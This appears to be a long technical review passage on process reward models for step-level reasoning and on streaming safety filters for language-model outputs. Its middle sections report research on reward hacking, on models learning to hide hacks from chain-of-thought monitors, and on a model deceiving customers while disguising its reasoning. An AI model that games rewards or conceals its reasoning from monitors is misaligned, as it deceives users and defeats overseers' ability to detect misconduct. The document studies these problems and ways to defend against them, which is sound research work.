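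The minimum of the step scores is the right score for the whole solution when all the steps depend on the same uncertainty. Suppose each of twenty steps scores 0.95, and the only uncertainty is whether the model has understood the question. Then the steps are either all right or all wrong, and the solution has a 0.95 chance of being right. The step scores alone don't determine how the errors are related, since the same scores would also fit a solution that is never right, if exactly one of the twenty steps were always wrong and each step were equally likely to be the wrong one.

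Whether a solution is scored by the product or the minimum of its step scores can change which solution wins. A solution with five steps at 0.90 has a product of 0.59 and a minimum of 0.90, while one with twenty steps at 0.95 has a product of 0.36 and a minimum of 0.95. The shorter solution wins under the product and loses under the minimum. The product is also 0.36 for a solution with one step at 0.36 and nineteen at 1, although only that twenty-step solution has an obvious place to look for an error.

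Neither rule suits every kind of score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) interprets its scores as roughly the chance that all steps so far are correct, so the last score covers the whole solution. Multiplying the scores would count uncertainty about the same steps repeatedly.

### Finding the first wrong step

Lightman and colleagues' annotators supplied 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions. The process reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, choosing among many GPT-4 solutions to each. In a smaller test with more closely matched training data, training on step labels also worked better than training on labels for whole solutions. These results made process supervision popular, but the researchers used the scores only to choose between solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

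The annotators labelled each solution only up to its first wrong step, and researchers have since built tests around the same idea. ProcessBench contains solutions from various language models to problems in four mathematics datasets. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, each solution comes with the position of its first error or a note that it has none. A detector has to give that position or accept the solution. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions, a, and on sound ones, b:

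F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so it is low if either is low. Jia and colleagues tested a process reward model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on continuation labels. On the easiest dataset, it found the first error in 42.5% of faulty solutions and accepted 97.4% of sound ones, for an F1 of 59.2. On the hardest, it found the first error in only 4.2% of faulty solutions but accepted 91.3% of sound ones. Its F1 was 8.1, while the ordinary average of the two accuracies is about 48.

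The first wrong step is a sensible target in mathematics because later steps inherit the error. If a model multiplies 6 by 518,400 and gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400, a next line that correctly copies the wrong number is hard to label. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* points out this difficulty with steps after an error, since they may apply a correct method to wrong numbers or a wrong method that happens to give correct numbers. Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling all the text up to a given step as a unit, so once an error appears, every longer unit contains it too.

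This makes the search a form of multiple instance learning in which one bad item makes the whole group bad. The final answer provides a label for the whole solution, and the process reward model has to locate where the error began. Jia and colleagues first scored each solution by the highest error score among its steps. Training soon failed. The model gave almost every early step an error score near zero and raised the score sharply at the last step. By then it had processed the whole solution, so it could predict the final label without locating the error.

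Their solution was a weighted sum:

p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

Here pₜ is the estimated chance that the text up to step t contains an error. A very small α gives nearly the maximum of these scores, and a very large α gives nearly their mean. For scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the maximum is 0.9 and the mean is 0.37, while α = 1 gives 0.52. Every step keeps some weight, so the early steps still affect the result.

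### Errors in continuation labels

A continuation label measures how likely a model is to succeed from a given step, so it depends on the model as well as the step. A correct first step in a very hard problem can have a low share of successful continuations because the model usually fails later, while a wrong step can have a high share because the model often corrects the mistake.

Suppose a step is labelled correct if at least one of eight continuations from it succeeds. If the model succeeds 10% of the time from a correct step, all eight continuations fail and the step is mislabelled in 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of cases. If the model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, that step is mislabelled in 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83% of cases. With 64 continuations, the correct step is almost never mislabelled, but the wrong step almost always is. More sampling therefore can't make this label a reliable test of correctness.

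*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses the second error by showing a judge model the step together with a continuation. The judge must label the step incorrect if the continuation corrects a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. The label then better reflects whether the step itself is correct, but it also depends on the judge.

Other results also suggest that automatically generated step labels are a poor substitute for careful ones. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a model trained on automatic labels. The strongest model in its comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, was trained with additional large-scale step supervision.

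### Step labels and final answers

Finding errors and choosing good solutions turn out to be different skills. Jia and colleagues trained six kinds of process reward model on the same 7-billion-parameter base model. They measured F1 on ProcessBench, then had each model choose among 8, 32 or 64 solutions to competition problems by three other language models:

| Method | Source of the training labels | First-error F1 | Correct solution chosen |
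|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Continuations from every step | 27.8 | 53.8% |
| SCAN | Continuations, with some noise removed | 29.1 | 54.2% |
| OmegaPRM | Continuations found by tree search | 30.8 | 46.1% |
| ImplicitPRM | Final answers | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| PQM | Ranking of steps, with an estimated first error | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| Weighted sum | Final answers | 40.2 | 55.2% |

Taking the most common answer was correct in 50.2% of cases, so two of the six did worse than a simple vote. Math-Shepherd was the worst at finding the first error but third best at choosing solutions. A score can rank solutions well if it drops anywhere in the incorrect ones, even at the wrong step. Success at choosing solutions is therefore weak evidence of success at finding the first error, so anyone who wants to show a user where the reasoning failed needs the first-error result.

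The weighted sum did best on both measures without any step labels, though Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method still trails models trained on human step labels. In another experiment, covering 14 subjects including law, psychology and physics, a model trained on step labels had an F1 of 49.5, compared with 46.0 for the weighted sum. But there the label for each whole solution came from the step labels, so a solution with a right answer and a bad step counted as wrong, even though its final answer alone wouldn't have revealed the error.

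In the same experiment, the model trained on step labels found the first error in 77.1% of faulty solutions, but it accepted only 36.4% of sound ones and reported nonexistent errors in the rest. A different threshold might improve the balance between missed errors and false alarms.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that when a process reward model's step scores are used directly as training rewards, a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's systematic mistakes, raising its scores without reasoning any better. Multiplying the step scores together can also create an incentive to write down less of the working. Twenty steps at 0.95 give a total score of 0.36, while five such steps give 0.77, so a model could improve its score by showing fewer steps.

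*Save the Good Prefix* describes a method that bases the reward for a failed solution on the share of steps before the first error. If a higher share earns a higher reward, a model can also raise its reward by adding trivial steps. A solution with three sound steps before a wrong final one has a share of 0.75, and six more trivial steps at the start would raise it to 0.9. Rewarding correct final answers avoids these incentives, but it also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by chance. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) combines the two kinds of reward, and its instructions for auditing solutions count guesses and skipped steps as flaws even when the answer is correct.

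### When no step is the first wrong one

Reasoning models often correct themselves. In the museum example, a model might write, "Children enter free. Wait, that's only on Sundays, so the total is £25." The first sentence is wrong, but the answer is right. If labelling stops at the first error, it records the mistake but gives no credit for noticing it, which is probably the more useful habit to reward.

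Jia and colleagues suggest extending their method to score only the claims that the model still relies on. Free entry for children would count as one of those claims after the first sentence. The model withdraws it in the second, so the error score should fall there, which would identify that sentence as the repair. They report no test of this extension, which would also need a reliable way to tell which claims a model has withdrawn.

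Other faults come from combining steps that are each acceptable. Suppose a model plans a dinner for a kitchen with one oven. One step roasts a chicken at 160°C from five until seven, and another bakes bread at 230°C at six. The first-error rule marks whichever step the model wrote second as the error, in this case the bread, even though moving either dish to another time would repair the plan.

Unlike the conflict in the dinner plan, which appears when the model writes the second step, an omission doesn't appear at a particular step, so developers sometimes add a score for a larger unit. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) scores each step of a doctor's note and gives each medical problem a separate score for completeness. In one example, a plan for a strained neck that left out an MRI scan got a completeness score of 0.11. *BioPRM* (2026) likewise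 predicts a verdict for each step of a laboratory procedure and one for the whole procedure.

Even a single step may need two checks. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers reasoning in which a model looks up documents as it goes. Each step must follow logically and be supported by the documents. Annotators in *GRACE* checked for this support. In the résumé experiment, neither check would reveal the influence of the candidate's name.

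### Penalties for what the reasoning admits

Lightman and colleagues hoped that process supervision would make models safer, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. But a model can also change what it writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example that Google found during development. A penalty for reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training.

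Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggested hacking rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

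The 61% figure measures vocabulary, so it overstates how many openly discussed hacks disappeared. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks and the number rose by 26%, in line with the features of its solutions. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A researcher tracking only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

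The model might have stopped discussing hacks for another reason, such as needing less written reasoning as it got better at them. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

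The incentive is easy to see from the reward:

total reward = task reward − λ · m,

where m is 1 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average and a shortcut earns 1. With a penalty λ of 0.8, an openly discussed shortcut earns 0.2, which is worse than honest work. But a shortcut that the model doesn't mention still earns 1. A larger penalty makes the open shortcut less attractive and doesn't affect the silent one.

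In Google's run, the reasoning didn't mention about one hack in nine even at the start, so training had silent hacks to reinforce. Before such training, a coding model might write, "The tests only check for 14, so I'll return 14," and a monitor could mark that sentence. After training with the penalty, the program still returns 14, but the reasoning omits the hack, so there is no sentence to mark.

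OpenAI had already run a deliberate version of this experiment. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper, used GPT-4o to read the chain of thought of stronger models such as o3-mini as they wrote code. This could detect reward hacking far better than looking at the models' actions and outputs alone. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, a small amount of training produced more capable and better-behaved models. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that, under stronger pressure, the models learned to hide their intentions in the reasoning.

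The early gains may occur because a model at first needs to write out a shortcut in order to carry it out. As long as it does, it can avoid the penalty only by giving up the shortcut. This would fit METR's view of the chain of thought as a scratchpad, and it implies that the penalty stops working once the model can take the shortcut without writing it out. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls the result implicit reward hacking, in which plausible but made-up reasoning hides the exploit. The paper tries to detect it from the amount of reasoning effort, since the wording is no longer reliable.

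Models can learn to disguise their reasoning even when training does not penalise that reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) repeats an experiment in which GPT-OSS-120B learned from artificial documents to conceal product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and threatened to shut the model down if it was caught. None of these documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, but the model began to disguise its own. In conversations about defective products, it denied the defect 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. The model therefore deceived the customer undetected in about a third of these conversations.

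Further training to make the reasoning easier to monitor raised both the rate of disclosure and the share of deceptive replies that the monitor caught. One version of this training eliminated the deception in the test. So the damage may be reversible, at least in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to conceal things.

### Reasoning with a reference to check against

These results are a reason not to penalise admissions, but they don't rule out supervising reasoning steps that can be checked against something outside the text. If a model writes that children enter free on a Saturday, a checker can compare the claim with the museum's notice. The model can't pass by rewording a wrong price, but it might pass by leaving the price out, so the checker also has to require a complete calculation.

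Formal proofs meet both conditions. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if it has a gap. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to produce step labels, then trains a process reward model to score the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. These labels are more reliable than labels from another model and cheaper than labels from an expert. But the trained model only approximates Lean's checks, and could accept a persuasive argument with a gap that Lean would reject.

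*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program, rather than a learned judge, to check whether each step's output matches a declared type. Nobody has to label steps, and there is no reward model to exploit. The check catches all structural errors but may miss errors in content. If a step should return a price, the program would reject a date but could accept £20 when the correct answer is £25.

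A check on content also does not show whether the wrong price came from the user's guess. The notice gives developers grounds to penalise the price itself. If the reasoning also contains the sentence "The user expects £20", they have good reason not to penalise that sentence, because it may be a monitor's only sign of what influenced the answer.

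## Filters that classify words, sentences or whole exchanges

A filter controls which of a model's outputs the user sees but, unlike rewards and penalties, doesn't change how the model writes. A streaming filter checks the output while the model is still writing, so it can stop a response partway. Its developers have to choose how often it checks separately from how much it reads. A filter that checks after every token can still read the prompt and everything written so far, but it can't read what comes next.

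### Delay

Yu and colleagues estimated how long users would have to wait for SentGuard, their sentence-level filter. They replayed responses that averaged 160 tokens in 16 short sentences, with each check taking 36 milliseconds:

| When the filter checks | Checks per response | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the whole response | 1 | 36 ms |
| After every sentence, while the model waits | 16 | 576 ms |
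| After every sentence, while the model writes the next one | 16 | 36 ms |

A single check at the end takes 36 milliseconds, but if the application holds back the response until the check is done, the user must also wait for the model to finish writing, which takes four seconds at 40 tokens per second.

SentGuard avoids this by checking each sentence while the model writes the next, and showing it only once it is approved. This works as long as the filter checks a sentence faster than the model writes one. At 320 tokens per second the model writes faster than the filter can check, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

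Checking after every token requires a much faster filter, since 160 checks of 36 milliseconds would take 5.8 seconds. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attached a small detector to the model's activations, which added 0.42 milliseconds per token. A linear probe needs even less computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

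### How false alarms add up

A filter that checks more often has more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags a harmless token with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless response of T tokens is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ.

With q = 1/10,000 and T = 1,000, the filter wrongly flags 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% of harmless responses. At 4,000 tokens, it flags 33%. To flag 1% at 1,000 tokens, it could make only about one error per 100,000 tokens. If the same 1,000 tokens form 40 sentences, a filter that checks once per sentence can make one error per 400 checks and flag the same 9.5% of harmless responses.

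Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share almost all their context. If false alarms come in runs of 20 tokens, the average response still has 0.1 wrongly flagged tokens, but only about 0.5% of responses contain any. The 9.5% is therefore close to the worst case for that error rate.

*Kelp* shows how large the effect can be in practice. Li and colleagues scored the same detectors under two rules. In one, the score at the last token decided the verdict. In the other, one flagged token anywhere was enough, as it would be in a filter that stops responses. These are some of the F1 scores:

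| Detector | WildGuard, last token | WildGuard, any token | MMSafetyBench, last token | MMSafetyBench, any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldHead | 0.585 | 0.331 | 0.764 | 0.710 |
| DSA:RTB | 0.690 | 0.458 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| DSA:PLR | 0.241 | 0.498 | 0.717 | 0.710 |
| Kelp | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.809 | 0.802 |

Three different detectors all scored 0.710 on MMSafetyBench. A detector that flagged every response would get the same score if 55% of the responses were harmful, so all three were probably flagging nearly everything. The any-token rule can also help, because it gives a detector more chances to catch harm, which may be why DSA:PLR improved on WildGuard.

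Kelp lost little because its training penalised scores that fluctuated. Li and colleagues had labels only for whole responses, so they assumed that harmful responses start harmless and end harmful. They labelled the first ten tokens harmless, gave the last ten the response's label, and penalised drops in the score in between.

### Learning where harm begins

Most safety datasets have one label per response, but a filter that runs while a response is being generated must decide at every token whether to stop it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a filter against information about chemical weapons by having it predict, at every token, the label of the complete response. Because a decision to stop can't be reversed, they gradually replaced each token's own score in training with the highest score so far. Together with a second classifier for prompts,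 the filter blocked 95% of attempts to get round the model's safety training, compared with 14% for the model alone. The two classifiers also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues point out a problem with using the response's label at every token. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph about household chemicals. One goes on to give storage advice and the other explains how to make a poison. If p is the filter's estimate of harm at the end of the shared paragraph, its average loss there is

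−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = ½. The filter learns to call a harmless paragraph 50% harmful. More generally, it learns the share of similar openings that end badly, which is a forecast and not a judgement of the text so far.

One solution is to create token labels, as Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) did for the Streaming Content Monitor in *From Judgment to Interference*. A language model labelled each sentence in a collection of responses, and a program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and all other words as harmless. The word "kitchen", for example, is labelled harmful whenever it appears in a harmful sentence, so the labels locate harm no more precisely than the sentence.

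The monitor learned from the token labels and the response labels together, with a third term to keep the two consistent:

L = α · L_token + (1 − α) · L_response + β · L_logic

L_logic = −log(1 − r + r · m).

Here r is the estimated probability that the response is harmful, and m is the highest estimated probability of harm among its tokens. When r is 0.9, the third term is 1.66 if m is 0.1 and 0.09 if m is also 0.9. The term is based on the assumption that every harmful response contains a harmful token.

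The monitor stops a response after flagging k tokens. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. All three sizes of the monitor had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) above 0.95 after reading 18% of a response on average.

Training on partial responses greatly reduced false alarms. A 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete responses wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it read them in full and 36.8% when it judged them token by token. The monitor of the same size, trained on partial responses, wrongly flagged 2.3%.

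However, the test was easier than real use. Li and colleagues kept a harmful response only if at least one sentence had a harmful label, and a harmless response only if none did. Their counts suggest that this removed about 9% of the harmful responses and 45% of the harmless ones. The removed harmful responses may include some whose harm was spread across sentences or came from an omission, and the removed harmless ones may include text that looks suspicious. Nearly 99% of the remaining harmful responses answered harmful prompts, so a filter could often judge them early by recognising a dangerous prompt and a reply that didn't begin with a refusal.

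Li and colleagues also used the monitor's scores to train a model. In ordinary DPO, every token of a rejected response counts equally. They multiplied each token's term by its harm score sₜ:

Σₜ sₜ · log [π(yₜ | …) / π_ref(yₜ | …)].

GPT-4.1 rated the resulting answers less harmful than those from ordinary DPO, but average helpfulness fell slightly, from 5.61 to 5.42 out of 10. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

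### Labels from continuations, and no token labels

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba used resampling to label tokens for its streaming filter. An unsafe response is cut off after each token, several models continue it from there, and a filter for complete responses judges the results. If at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial, a judge model then assesses only the text up to that token. The first token that fails both tests, and every token after it, get the response's label.

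The continuation test detects when a model is likely to write something harmful next, which can happen while the text is still harmless. Used alone, this test would sometimes put the boundary too early, so the judge moves the boundary to a point where a reader can see the harm.

The streaming version scored only about two points lower than the version that reads complete responses. To test its timing, the team had people mark the first unsafe sentence, because annotators rarely agreed on the first unsafe token. The team discarded inconsistent annotations, and the filter's first flag fell in the marked sentence in 86.0% of the 813 remaining responses. This is good evidence that the filter can find where unsafe content begins when that point is clear, but discarding inconsistent annotations probably removed the responses where it was unclear.

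Cunningham and colleagues kept the response labels and changed the loss instead. Their probe gives each token a score zₜ, which they average over the last M = 16 tokens to smooth out isolated spikes:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) · (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁), with m = M.

They then weight the loss at each position by how harmful the text seems there:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ).

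BCE is the usual loss for a yes-or-no label, y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Suppose τ is 1 and a harmful response has two positions, a harmless opening with a smoothed score of −4 and a dangerous passage with a score of 3. The opening gets a weight of about 0.001, so its low score adds almost nothing to the loss. If a harmless response has the same two scores, the 3 is a false alarm, and it gets nearly all the weight, so the loss is high. In tests on recorded attacks, smoothing and weighting each helped, and the combination worked best.

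Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, avoided training a streaming filter altogether. They took a filter for complete responses and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. For each feature j, they found its highest value anywhere in each response and compared these values between unsafe and safe responses:

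sⱼ = (mean for unsafe − mean for safe) / (standard deviation for unsafe + standard deviation for safe).

They kept the features with the highest sⱼ, typically 32. A token's risk is the sum of its values for these features, each weighted by its sⱼ. The filter stops the response when the risk passes a threshold.

NExT-Guard's average F1 on responses was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best streaming filter trained on token labels. But the whole advantage came from one of the three datasets, Safe-RLHF, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. On BeaverTails it scored 81.2 against 84.6, and on Aegis 2.0 the two were almost level. Fang and colleagues chose the features using labelled examples from public benchmarks, so part of the gain on Safe-RLHF may come from matching that dataset's standard for "unsafe" more closely.

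Their timing test is more informative. In 300 responses with easily located harm, people marked the first unsafe token. NExT-Guard's stops followed roughly the same distribution as these marks. The Streaming Content Monitor and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard stopped many responses near the beginning, before anything unsafe had appeared. Fang and colleagues suspect that these two filters were reacting to keywords. The early stops affect how to read the monitor's 18% figure, because the test behind that figure counts a stop as a success if the complete response is harmful, even if the harm hasn't started yet.

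### Checking sentence by sentence

SentGuard was trained on 62,000 complete and partial conversations. The partial ones end at sentence boundaries, with extra examples from around the first unsafe sentence. Adding them raised the share of unsafe WildGuardTest responses caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%.

Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. The averages hide large differences:

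| Benchmark | Unsafe, caught within one sentence | Unsafe, caught within two sentences | Safe, flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 83.5% | 7.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 96.4% | 98.3% | 15.2% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 83.5% | 88.7% | 4.5% |
| StreamSafe | 54.6% | 89.8% | about 4.8% |

Every filter in the comparison flagged at least 10% of the safe responses in Safe-RLHF, so the benchmark probably counts some borderline text as safe. StreamSafe includes the model's reasoning before its answer, which may explain why one sentence was so often not enough.

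Training on partial text evidently matters more for false alarms than the number of checks does, so the choice to check by sentence doesn't explain SentGuard's results on its own. Yu and colleagues also tested filters designed for complete responses by running them after every sentence. LlamaGuard 3 had an F1 of 91.8 on complete StreamSafe responses, but it flagged 59.4% of the safe ones when run after every sentence. Qwen3Guard's streaming version checks after every token, yet it flagged only 12.6% of the safe responses. Its average false-alarm rate over the five benchmarks was 9.3%, not far above SentGuard's. SentGuard had a clearer advantage in catching harm early, since Qwen3Guard's streaming version caught only 52.8% of unsafe WildGuardTest responses within two sentences.

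### Words that need later context

Even a well-trained filter may have to classify a response before the rest of it has been generated. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text on preventing drug overdoses, which a token-level filter may block at the word "overdose". In the paper's system, when the fast filter flags a response, a second version of the model predicts a summary of what comes next and assesses whether the whole response would be safe. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

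The prediction step cut the share of harmless but sensitive responses that the system wrongly blocked from 28.71% to 7.20%, averaged over four benchmarks. The share of successful attacks barely changed, from 12.03% without the step to 12.51% with it. The 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard, a larger filter that doesn't use prediction, wrongly blocked 11.41%, but more attacks succeeded against it. The second model needs time to write its reasoning, so the application has to either hold back new text until the verdict arrives or risk showing some of it.

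Another way to reduce false alarms is to require more evidence from the text already written. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that streaming probes often relied on a few technical terms, which caused false alarms in legitimate scientific conversations. They kept the 16-token averages but trained the probe on the mean of the K highest ones:

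z = (1/K) · Σ z̄ₜ, summed over the K highest-scoring windows, with K = 8.

They also penalised uneven scores for harmless examples. They left this penalty out for harmful examples because real evidence of harm can appear in separate places, and applying the penalty there made detection worse. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier streaming probes. The improvement was small on more general high-stakes conversations.

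The eight windows can all come from the same part of the text. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so eight consecutive windows span only 23 tokens. The rule therefore requires a suspicious passage rather than a suspicious word or a pattern across the whole response.

### Judging the prompt and response together

Some output looks harmless without its prompt. Sharma and colleagues used one classifier for the prompt and another for the output, so neither could evaluate the two together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and evaluates the response in that context as the model writes it.

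They paid people to search for ways past each system, using questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The table includes two cheaper systems that they built afterwards:

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Share of ordinary traffic flagged |
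|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half the rate of vulnerabilities of the other system, with 2 in 226,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000. These counts are too small to be strong evidence that context caused the drop. If the two systems were equally strong, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time.

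The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison much, because earlier work found that the classifiers mattered most. But the exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old output classifier, so some of the improvement may come from its size. Testing the same classifier with and without the prompt would isolate the value of context. The argument for including the prompt doesn't depend on this experiment, because no filter can tell two identical replies apart without seeing the prompts.

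The final system combines a token-level check with an exchange-level one. A probe reads the activations of the model throughout the response and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. The verdict for these exchanges depends on a weighted sum of both scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

In a month-long trial on ordinary traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Out of a million exchanges, the classifier would recheck 55,000 and the system would flag 500. This arrangement makes false alarms much less of a problem, because a mistaken flag from the probe usually leads only to some extra computing. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the 0.05% isn't a false-alarm rate.

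### Which faults a filter can stop

These results mostly concern dangerous or otherwise unsafe content, where stopping a response early prevents some of the harm. Stopping at token t makes sense only if no likely ending would make the response acceptable. If c stands for a possible continuation, the condition is

min over likely c of F(x, y₁, …, yₜ, c) > θ.

A slur directed at the user meets this condition as soon as the model completes the word. A mistake in reasoning often doesn't, because the model may correct it in the next sentence, and an omission can't meet it until the response is nearly over.

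The five behaviours need different kinds of evidence:

| Fault | Earliest sensible check | Evidence beyond the response |
|---|---|---|
| Slur aimed at the user | The word | Usually none |
| Bigoted agreement, such as "Most of them, yes" | The sentence | The prompt |
| Flattery | The sentence | The work it praises |
| Agreement with a false claim | The sentence that takes a position | The prompt and the facts |
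| Advice without needed criticism | The end of the response | The prompt and what good advice should include |
| Lie | The false statement | The facts and evidence of what the model believes |
| Misleading selection of true statements | The end of the response | The question and the facts left out |
| Reasoning that misreports a source | The end of the step | The source |
| Reasoning that hides the influence of a hint | No point in a single response | Repeated runs with and without the hint |
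| Subtle bug in code | The end of the function or program | Tests and the surrounding code |

A filter can wait until the end of a sentence to check whether a slur is being quoted, but the user may see the word before then.

An exchange classifier has the prompt but may not have the facts, so it can't catch every sycophantic reply. When it does catch one, having the model rewrite the reply with the correction or the missing criticism is better than stopping it partway, which would leave the user with half an answer.

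Lies are harder to handle with a probe followed by a classifier, because the classifier may not be able to tell a lie from an honest mistake by reading the exchange. The second check could instead ask the model the same question without pressure, as in the MASK benchmark. That is too slow for every response but could be practical for the few that the probe flags.

It is easier to delay code for a check than to delay conversation. An application can let the model finish a function, run the tests and show the code only if it passes. A filter that stopped the model at `range(last)` in `best_total` would be right only if no later line added the missing days.
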